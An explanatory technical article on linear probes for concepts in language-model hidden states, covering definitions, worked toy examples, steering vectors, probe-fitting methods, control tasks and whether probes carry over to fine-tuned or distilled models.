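# Linearly encoded concepts in neural networks: testing for them with linear probes and knowing when a second model shares them

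## Representations, concepts and probes

A concept is linearly encoded in a neural network when a linear classifier can detect it from the vectors of numbers that the network computes between input and output. Examples of such concepts are "this statement is true" and "this request is harmful". The classifier is called a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector and compares the sum with a threshold, without changing the network.

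Much of the appeal of probes is that they require little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini already computes its internal vectors to answer, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas using a second language model of similar ability to read every conversation could double the total.

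Anyone who relies on a probe needs to know whether the concept is linearly readable in the current model, and whether it will also be readable in another, such as a successor or a smaller copy. Labelled examples and some care can settle the first question. The second is harder because one would like the answer before labelling and fitting all over again, and until recently there was little theory to go on. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models with similar logits (raw output scores) must share their linearly encoded concepts, to a degree determined by how close the logits are.

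### From a text to a probability

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Stanford lecture slides (2025), the text is "So long and thanks for all" and the model picks "the". Many other tasks can be written as next-token prediction. To find out whether a sentence is friendly, one can add "The sentiment of the sentence is:" after it and check which next word the model gives the highest probability.

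Between the tokens and the probabilities there are only vectors. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, and each layer of the network then adds something to it. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, a layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then reworks the vector at each position separately. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) writes the step for position i compactly:

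x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), and then new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The intermediate vectors are called hidden states, and they are long. The four mid-sized models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have hidden states of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers each.

The vector that comes out at the end, just before the output layer, is the embedding f(x), a list of m numbers computed from the whole text x. (The word has a second use in the field. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), for instance, applies it to the starting vector of a token, which is a different thing.) For each token y the model also holds a vector of the same length, the unembedding g(y). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up gives the dot product f(x)·g(y), and this number is the token's logit. Logits can have any size and either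 sign. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all k tokens:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Adding one fixed vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits of a text by the same amount, which cancels in the fraction. Nielsen and colleagues use such a vector to centre the unembeddings so that they sum to zero. The logits of any text x then also sum to zero, and u(x) is the list of these logits.

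Suppose a toy model has m = 2 and a vocabulary of "yes", "no" and "maybe", with unembeddings g(yes) = (2, 0), g(no) = (−1, 1) and g(maybe) = (−1, −1). Each input is a statement followed by a question asking whether it is right. If the layers produce the embedding (1, 1) for "Paris is in France", the logits are 2·1 + 0·1 = 2 for "yes", −1 + 1 = 0 for "no" and −1 − 1 = −2 for "maybe". Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which add up to 8.52, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

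The free textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, August 2026 release) has a chapter that explains transformers and their training in detail.

### A probe in the same example

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, a standard classifier. It has a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the embedding f(x), and a single number b, the bias. The probe computes the score w·f(x) + b and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept holds. A probability above 0.5, equivalent to a score above zero, counts as a yes.

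For the concept "this statement is true" in the toy model, take w = (2, 1) and b = −1. "Paris is in France" then scores 2·1 + 1·1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. Three more statements, with invented embeddings, fill out the picture:

| Statement | Embedding | Logits (yes, no, maybe) | Probabilities (yes, no, maybe) | Probe score | Probe's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 2 | 0.88 |
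| Rome is in Italy | (2, 0) | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995, 0.002, 0.002 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Peru | (−1, 1) | −2, 2, 0 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in Chile | (0, −1) | 0, −1, 1 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | −2 | 0.12 |

The probe's boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, which here is the line 2f₁ + f₂ = 1. The drawing shows f₁ on the horizontal axis and f₂ on the vertical axis, with a plus for each true statement and an x for each false one.

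```
            \
 1    x       \       +
                \
 0                \           +
                    \
-1            x       \
                        \
     -1       0       1       2
```

When a vector has 4,096 numbers instead of two, the boundary is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions instead of a line. The score is still the vector's distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w, and its sign still shows which side the vector is on. As Tsatsos points out, a vector can therefore move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

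The bottom row of the table shows why someone might want to use a probe instead of asking the model. After "Lima is in Chile", the most likely token is "maybe", and "yes" is more likely than "no", yet the embedding lies well on the false side of the line. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out whether real models behave this way. The weights are invented too. Fitting a plain logistic regression would not have converged to them, because a line separates these four points perfectly, and in that case there are no best weights, since larger ones always fit a little better. According to lecture slides from MIT, the usual remedy is to penalize large weights.

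A linear probe tests whether a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer's vectors, which is a narrower question than whether the information is there at all. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion, printed once as hexadecimal code and once as a picture. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person recognize the lion. Similarly, the later layers of a network cannot recover information about the input that earlier layers have lost, but they can rearrange what remains so that a linear classifier can use it. Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block they measured. When a probe fails, the concept may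 therefore still be present in the vectors in a form that no linear classifier can read.

### A short history

Linear structure in learned vectors first drew wide attention through work on words. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported that the word vectors of a recurrent language model obeyed a rough arithmetic, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". How well this worked depended heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger one from 2016. Alain and Bengio (preprint 2016, workshop paper 2017) studied the layers of a network instead, using classifiers that they called "probes" and compared to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis"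 spread after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A good share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it, so the count shows how widely the phrase is used more than how much evidence there is for the hypothesis.

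### Why the next model matters

Lee and colleagues contrast language models with the universe that physicists study, which does not change while they gather evidence. Developers replace language models, and a result about one model's vectors may not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture. In Tsatsos's study, each of the four base models had at least two successors within months, one tuned by its developer to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length. Making a new probe for each successor means collecting labelled prompts again, recording the new model's hidden states and fitting the probe to them.

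A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when both models give the same answers. An invertible linear map T replaces each entry of a vector with a fixed weighted sum of all its entries, and another linear map can undo the change. Rotations and stretches are examples. Two models are linearly equivalent if f(x) = T f′(x) for every text x and their unembeddings differ by the matching map, so that every logit is the same. Suppose the toy model has a twin in which all embeddings and unembeddings are rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. The embedding of "Paris is in France" moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and the unembedding of "yes" from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but their dot product is still 2. All other dot products are also unchanged, so the two models give identical outputs. But the old probe, with weights (2, 1), now gives "Paris is in France" a score of −2 and "Lima is in Chile" a score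 of 1, and gets both wrong. Rotating the weights as well, to (−1, 2), restores all four original scores. A linear probe can therefore still read the concept in the twin, even though the old probe can't, so "will it be readable in that one?" can mean either whether some linear probe would work on the new model or whether the old one still does.

Separately trained models hardly ever agree exactly, and the customary measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the KL divergence. For a single text it is

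KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y|x) log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

and one then averages over texts. It is zero only if the two models agree. Since p weights each term, unlikely tokens count for little. Suppose a second model gave "maybe" a probability of 0.001 after "Paris is in France", where the toy model gives 0.016, and shared out the difference between the other two tokens in proportion. The gap between the logits of "yes" and "maybe" would widen from 4 to 6.8, and yet the KL divergence would be only about 0.03. Logit distance, which compares the logits directly, gives such a change far more weight.

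The difference matters because developers commonly minimise KL divergence when they make one model from another. Distillation means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's original 2015 method trains the student on labelled data and also minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Nielsen and colleagues show that this divergence can be very small even when the student has lost concepts that the teacher encoded linearly.

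For small reasoning models, "distillation" now usually refers to a looser procedure, in which developers fine-tune an existing base model on reasoning written out by a stronger one. DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study this way, using about 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. An auditor who has a probe for the base model Qwen2.5-14B and wants to know whether it still works after this fine-tuning therefore compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, rather than with its teacher, R1. The fine-tuning may well have moved the model's outputs away from those of the base.

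## How to define a linearly encoded concept

An auditor checking whether a fine-tuned model still encodes "this statement is true" needs a definition precise enough that a model can fail to meet it. Nielsen and colleagues give such a definition for the embedding f(x), and it is stricter than what most people mean when they report that a probe works.

### The definition and two weaker claims

A concept, in their usage, is a function that assigns to each input a probability distribution over C values. "This statement is true" has C = 2, and for one particular statement the distribution might be 0.88 for true and 0.12 for false. The concept is linearly encoded in f if there exist C weight vectors w₁, …, w_C, each with m entries, and C biases b₁, …, b_C such that, for every input x and every value c,

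exp(w_c·f(x) + b_c) / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ) = p(c|x)

The right-hand side is the concept. The left-hand side is a probe, which computes one score per value and then applies the same softmax that the model applies to its logits. With two values, the probe reduces to the logistic regression of the toy model, whose weight vector is the difference between the weights for "true" and "false". The definition requires that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't specify how to find them or require the model to use the concept.

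The demanding part is the equals sign. Divide the probability of one value by that of another, take the logarithm, and the denominators cancel:

log( p(c|x) / p(c′|x) ) = (w_c − w_c′)·f(x) + b_c − b_c′

The log-odds must therefore be a linear function of the embedding, plus a constant. In the toy model, "Paris is in France" has log-odds of 2 and "Lima is in Chile" has −2. A statement whose embedding lay halfway between theirs would need log-odds of 0, or a probability of one half.

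Linear separability is a weaker property: some flat boundary has all the true statements on one side and all the false ones on the other. Suppose the concept swapped the probabilities of the two true statements in the toy model, so that "Paris is in France" got 0.95 and "Rome is in Italy" 0.88. The old line would still separate true from false, but no weights and bias could produce the four probabilities. The reason is that five times the France embedding plus twice the Chile one equals four times the Italy embedding plus three times the Peru one:

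5·(1, 1) + 2·(0, −1) = 4·(2, 0) + 3·(−1, 1)

Any linear score must satisfy the same relation. The original scores do, with both sides equal to 6. After the swap, the left side is 11 and the right side is 2.

Saying that a probe is 90% accurate is an even weaker claim, since one example in ten is on the wrong side of the boundary. Accuracy can also understate how well a probe captures a concept. If a concept gives every input a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, a probe that reproduces those probabilities exactly will still be right only 60% of the time on labels drawn from them.

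Nielsen and colleagues note that, under this definition, a linearly encoded concept divides the embedding space into convex regions, with a different value most likely in each. If two embeddings lie in a convex region, so does every point on the straight line between them. We can therefore rule out linear encoding for a concept that is "yes" at two points and "no" halfway between them.

### What a probe trained on hard labels encodes

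Most datasets label a statement as true or false, which means a probability of 1 or 0. No concept with such labels meets the definition, because exponentials are always positive and so the softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Multiplying the toy probe's weights and bias by 5 raises the score of "Paris is in France" from 2 to 10 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.99995. Multiplying the original values by 10 brings the probability within about two billionths of 1. If the labels are linearly separable, the match becomes perfect only in the limit of infinite weights.

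With a trained probe, the linearly encoded concept is therefore the probe's own soft output, the 0.88, rather than the label "true". This holds by construction, even for a probe with random weights, so the definition doesn't guarantee that an encoded concept means anything. Nearly all the work of probing is in testing empirically whether the soft output tracks the truth of statements.

The soft output also depends on how the tester fitted the probe. A stronger penalty on large weights gives smaller weights and probabilities nearer to one half, so two testers with the same data can end up with slightly different concepts. Very large weights are also a problem when the aim is to find the concept again in a second model, because the bound that Nielsen and colleagues prove for that case quadruples when the weights double.

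Their definition covers only f(x), the vector just before the output layer. Most people who fit probes in effect use the same formula with a hidden state from an earlier layer in place of f(x), but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Word pairs, probes and steering

An older formalisation starts from words instead of labelled inputs. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observed that researchers used "linear representation" in three senses:

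- **Subspace.** The differences between paired words share a direction, so that g(queen) − g(king) is parallel to g(woman) − g(man).
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the probability of a concept's value from the embedding.
- **Intervention.** Adding a steering vector to the embedding changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Given that the next word is either "queen" or "king", the softmax denominators cancel and the log-odds of "queen" are f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)). If all the pairs for a concept share a direction, that direction is a probe for the concept and needs no training. In the toy model, the direction from "no" to "yes" is (3, −1). It is a probe for whether the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". This is a different concept from whether the statement is true, as we saw in the "Lima is in Chile" example, although the toy model encodes both linearly.

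If the French text in the training set were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French could also pick up maleness, whereas a direction built from word pairs would not.

To intervene on a concept, a vector must also leave causally separable concepts unchanged. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A steering vector for gender should raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting those of "roi" over "king". Its dot product must therefore be positive with the gender direction and zero with the direction of every concept separable from gender. The gender direction itself usually fails the second condition, since it may well have a non-zero dot product with the language direction.

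Park and colleagues fix this by replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is chosen so that the word-pair directions of causally separable concepts always have an inner product of zero. Multiplying a concept's word-pair direction by M then yields its steering vector, so all three senses describe one object. To find M without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French doesn't help predict whether it is male. This assumption narrows M to a family of matrices, and they pick the simplest, M = Cov(g)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. They acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring it to the others in the family.

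They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, mostly grammatical forms and translations. For 26 of the concepts, the word pairs lined up with the direction estimated from the concept's other pairs far better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, but the male–female direction did not. In the steering test, as they added larger multiples of the gender vector to the embedding of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

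Park and colleagues found that most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, and took this as support for that inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) objected to this evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, because nearly any two directions in a high-dimensional space look orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for n = 4,096. Using Cov(g)⁻¹ strengthens the effect because it amounts to rescaling the space so that the unembeddings spread equally in all directions.

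The experiments behind the objection are persuasive. They mainly address a follow-up paper by Park's group on hierarchies of concepts. Categories made of unrelated words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") produced the same geometry as real ones, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix. Words for joy were orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to point in the opposite direction.

This doesn't undermine the alignment of word pairs, since Park and colleagues compared it with random pairs in the same space. The steering result depends on the same alignment. The steering vector enters just before the output layer, so it shifts the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by its dot product with g(queen) − g(king), which is positive whenever the pair lines up with the concept's direction. The small effect on other concepts is weaker evidence, for the reason Golechha and colleagues give.

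The reliance on word pairs is the more serious limit for an auditor. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful, so truthfulness has no pairs to compare. Pairs can also be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nielsen and colleagues' definition avoids both problems by counting any function of the input as a concept, but someone has to supply the labels.

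### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of m numbers, and people often use one where the other belongs. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that this is risky because the two can change differently under the same linear map. Suppose an invertible linear map T changes every vector h into h′ = Th. A steering vector v is the difference between two such vectors, so it becomes Tv. A probe with weights w must give the same scores as before, so its new weights w′ must satisfy w′·(Th) = w·h for every h, which gives w′ = (T⁻¹)ᵀw.

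For a rotation the inverse transpose is T itself, and the difference is invisible. A stretch brings it out. Let T double the first coordinate and leave the second alone:

T = ( 2 0 ; 0 1 ),  (T⁻¹)ᵀ = ( ½ 0 ; 0 1 )

We define v as the average embedding of the toy model's two true statements minus the average embedding of its two false ones. Steering vectors are often computed this way.

| | Before the stretch | After the stretch |
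|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Paris is in France" | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Steering vector v | (2, 0.5) | (4, 0.5) |
| Probe weights w | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe score, with bias −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in score from adding v | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Angle between w and v | 13° | 38° |

If the unembeddings transform in the same way as the probe, the two models are linearly equivalent, and everything that affects behaviour is the same in both columns. The angle between the probe and the steering vector differs, so a claim like "the truth probe and the truth steering vector nearly coincide" describes one set of coordinates rather than the function the model computes. Comparing the two by cosine, or adding probe weights to a hidden state as if they were a displacement, implicitly chooses an inner product.

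The causal inner product does better here than its critics' argument about right angles might suggest, because the covariance of the unembeddings changes along with the coordinates. Cov(g)⁻¹ therefore always converts a probe into a proper displacement. In the toy model, it turns the probe (2, 1) into the displacement (1, 1.5). In the stretched model, it turns (1, 1) into (2, 1.5), which is the same displacement after the stretch. This does not show that the displacement is good for steering. In one application to truthfulness that Nguyen and Leng cite, steering with raw probe weights worked much worse than steering with differences between hidden states.

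A similar problem arises in fitting the probe, because the usual penalty on the squared length of w can change under T unless T is a rotation or reflection. Two models with identical outputs can therefore yield probes that give slightly different probabilities, even when the probes are fitted to the same labelled statements with the same penalty term.

### Features that no single direction captures

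Lee and colleagues, following a distinction that Smith drew in 2024, separate two hypotheses that often go under one name. The strong hypothesis is that linear directions represent all the features a network uses, and the weak one is that they represent some of them. Counterexamples have refuted the strong hypothesis. The weak one is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply to a counterexample that the hypothesis does not apply to that feature.

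The best-known counterexamples are the days of the week and the months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in order around one circle and the months around another. To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 day problems and 125 of the 144 month problems correctly. They then set the hidden state's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the hidden state with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day.

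The days of the week form a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A single direction cannot represent this circular order, but a linear probe can still read it. The probe that Engels and colleagues used maps the hidden state linearly to two numbers, the cosine and sine of the day's angle. A softmax can then identify the day from these two numbers. If each day has a weight vector of length 10 that points to its place on a circle of radius 1, the correct day scores 10, its two neighbours score 6.2 and the other four score below zero, so the correct day gets a probability of about 0.96. "Which day is it?" therefore fits the definition of Nielsen and colleagues, applied to a hidden state, with C = 7 and all seven weight vectors in one plane. "Is it the weekend?" also fits, because a line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days. "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?"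 does not, at least from the circle alone, because those three days alternate with the others around the circle and no line can separate the two groups.

Concepts encoded by a vector's length instead of its direction are a harder case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with hidden states of 48 or 64 numbers, encoded the token at each position by magnitude, in nested layers like those of an onion. Any direction through these layers crosses several of them. A linear probe fails the convexity test here because the midpoint between two points on opposite sides of an outer layer lies in the core, outside that layer. Networks with hidden states of 128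 or more numbers stored the tokens in linear subspaces instead. The result therefore refutes the strong hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that large language models encode concepts by magnitude.

Because such results vary from case to case, Lee and colleagues argue that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-formed question. A claim can be tested only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. Even a feature name such as "gender" may be too vague. One study of gender tested whether "king" could become "queen", while another used sentences that began "I asked the nurse a question". Similarly, what a probe can read from a network trained on Othello depends on whether one labels the pieces by colour or by player.

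Their proposed definition adds a loss function and a tolerance ε. A feature is linearly represented if some linear map of the vectors at that layer predicts it with an average loss of at most ε on that dataset. The definition of Nielsen and colleagues is the strictest case, with the final vector, KL divergence as the loss and ε = 0. If the loss is instead the share of wrong answers, the claim is about accuracy, which is reasonable as long as the tester fixed ε beforehand.

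Lee and colleagues distinguish this claim from a second one, that the model uses the representation to produce its output. A probe cannot establish the second claim, which requires an intervention with a predicted effect, like the one on the calendar circles.

### Why training might produce linear encoding

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that next-token training favours linear structure, which would be a reason to look for it in other models. In their simplified picture of language, every word is determined by a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female", and each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the others open, and only the fixed ones affect what comes next.

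In contexts that leave gender open, the model's log-odds of "queen" over "king" are f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)), and those of "woman" over "man" are f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man)). If gender is independent of the other concepts and the model has learned the right odds, the two log-odds are equal in every such context. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every embedding in a set are identical within the space those embeddings span. The two word differences are therefore parallel within the span of these contexts' embeddings, which is Park and colleagues' subspace sense.

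Independence is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues give another argument that doesn't need it. When a context does settle the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. A softmax probability can approach zero only if the dot products grow without limit, as they do in a probe trained on hard labels. For a simplified part of the training problem, with the embeddings held fixed, they prove that gradient descent turns all the word differences for a concept towards one direction as they grow. If the embeddings and unembeddings are trained together from suitable starting values, they also align with each other.

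In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences that should be parallel was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, differences between embeddings of translated sentences aligned better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower. This is expected because real language breaks the assumptions. Words are ambiguous, and many concepts, such as truthfulness, do not correspond to any token.

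The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, so it gives a reason to expect similar word-pair directions in a model's successors. However, it applies only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues observe that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that nobody has a good explanation for this. They also cite evidence that linear relations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B emerged for facts whose terms often appear together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and chief executives.

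### What to write down before testing

Someone about to test for a concept should fix the following before collecting any data:

- The exact version of the model. A fine-tuned model is not its base model.
- The layer, and the token whose vector the probe will read.
- The concept's possible values, who or what assigns them, and whether the labels are hard or are probabilities.
- The source of the inputs. A result for short statements about cities does not automatically extend to legal arguments.
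- The form of the probe, including whether it has a bias and how heavily the fit penalises large weights.
- The loss, and the level of it that would count as failure.
- Whether the claim is that a probe can read the concept or that the model uses it. For use, the tester also needs an intervention and a prediction of how the output will change.
- The inner product, if the conclusion will mention angles or lengths or if probe weights will serve as a steering vector. Yao and colleagues would have the tester also check that the conclusion holds in every coordinate system that gives the same outputs.

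## How to fit a linear probe and judge its score

Fitting a linear probe takes a few lines of code once the tester has written down the model, the layer and the concept. Most of the work is assembling the texts beforehand and ruling out uninteresting explanations for a high score afterwards.

### The procedure in order

The first step is to collect texts with known labels, about as many for one value of the concept as for the other. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained a probe to detect when a model has answered a quiz question wrongly. They sampled 32 answers to each question from three models of two to three billion parameters, removed duplicates and labelled each answer by matching it against a reference answer. They used 20,000 questions for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Splitting by question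 matters because several answers to the same question are nearly identical, and testing a probe on near-copies of its training data inflates its score.

Next the tester runs the texts through the model and records a hidden state for each. The usual choice is the last token, the only position where attention can draw on the whole text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token separated the labels better than taking the maximum over all tokens. As for the layer, they settled in advance on one a little before the middle. A later sweep over ten depths showed that this had cost them at most 0.004 in average AUROC. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

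The tester then standardises the vectors by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training texts alone. Raw scales differ widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per entry, within each class, of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. If the vectors aren't standardised, a penalty on large weights that hardly affects one model's probe could shrink the other's weights almost to zero.

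After fitting, the tester uses the validation texts to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, and looks at the test texts only once, at the end. Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The tester splits the examples into, for example, five parts, and for each part fits a probe to the other four and tests it on that part. Related examples have to stay in the same part, so *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection in construction photographs, kept both images of each of its 355 matched pairs together.

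### Three formulas for the weights

Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors of the positive and negative training examples, and Σ the covariance within each class, pooled over the two. There are three common ways to get a probe's weights w:

- **Difference of means:** w = μ₁ − μ₀.
- **Linear discriminant analysis (LDA):** w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).
- **Logistic regression:** the w and b that minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−sᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where sᵢ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones.

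For the first two, with balanced classes, the bias puts the boundary halfway between the class means.

On the four statements of the toy model, the difference of means is (2, 0.5), the same vector used for steering earlier. The two true statements differ from each other mainly along a line that slopes down to the right, and so do the two false ones, so this variation has nothing to do with truth. LDA multiplies by Σ⁻¹ to discount this variation and gives (46, 28), which puts much more relative weight on the second entry. These weights are absurdly large, giving "Paris is in France" a score of 44, which is near-certainty based on only four examples.

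LDA goes wrong in this way whenever data are scarce, because it has to estimate a whole covariance matrix, which has about 4.7 million entries for vectors of 3,072 numbers. Bhandari and colleagues calculate the error when the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 examples, the estimated variances would range from 0.37 to 1.94, and inverting the matrix inflates the directions with the lowest estimates. With their full 1.22 million examples, the estimates would range from 0.90 to 1.10. In Llama-3.2-3B, going from the small sample to the full one raised the test AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610.

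When there are fewer examples than entries, Σ has no inverse at all. The remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means, and a small one approaches LDA. Sadeghi and Becker tried the whole range and got the best probes, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average variance per entry. The plain difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. In the toy model, the average variance is 0.875, and using it as λ gives weights of (1.96, 0.93), close to the (2, 1) we picked by hand.

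Logistic regression and LDA find the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and data are unlimited. They are also close in practice. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), similarity scores that used the logistic regression direction as the reference correlated above 0.99 with scores that used the LDA direction.

Logistic regression is the sensible default for reading a concept, since it requires no assumption about how each class is distributed. LDA suits datasets too large to fit in memory, because one can accumulate the means and covariances while streaming the data. The difference of means is worth trying when there are few examples, or when the same direction will also be used for steering.

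Evidence is mixed on how much accuracy the difference of means gives up. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found it about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements, though they also used a version corrected for covariance. Bhandari and colleagues found it was the weakest linear method on validation data in all three models, but in one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, it beat every other probe on a new dataset of questions about obscure topics.

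### What the penalty changes

A hidden state often has more entries than there are training examples. In that case a linear boundary can almost always fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training texts is not evidence that the hidden state encodes the concept.

When many boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, the penalty determines which one the fit produces. As λ approaches zero, the boundary moves to where it is farthest from the nearest examples of either class, so a few unusual texts determine it. As λ grows, the examples contribute more equally, and the direction of w turns towards the difference of means. The penalty therefore changes what the probe measures as well as how confident its predictions are. Software often uses C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, and C = 1 on standardised vectors is a common starting point. If the probabilities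 matter, validation loss is a better basis for choosing between values than accuracy or AUROC, which don't measure overconfidence.

### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy reflects the vectors and how much the probe could have achieved by memorising. They used vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech categories. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random category, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because these categories are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their categories. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

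| Probe | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural-network probe scores only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, yet it can memorise nearly everything. This is the best-known argument for linear probes, though the first row shows that they can memorise a lot too. Limiting the rank helped both kinds of probe. Dropout, which randomly zeroes entries during training, did almost nothing for the neural-network probe, although it was then the most popular way to limit what a probe could memorise.

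Selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the method credits the probe with all of the accuracy on the control task, because it assumes the vectors hold no information about that task. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection. The same linear probe scored about 65% on the control task with vectors from ELMo's second layer, 71% with the first layer and 76% with an untrained network, because word identity is easier to read from some vectors than from others. Selectivity therefore works best for comparing probes on the same vectors.

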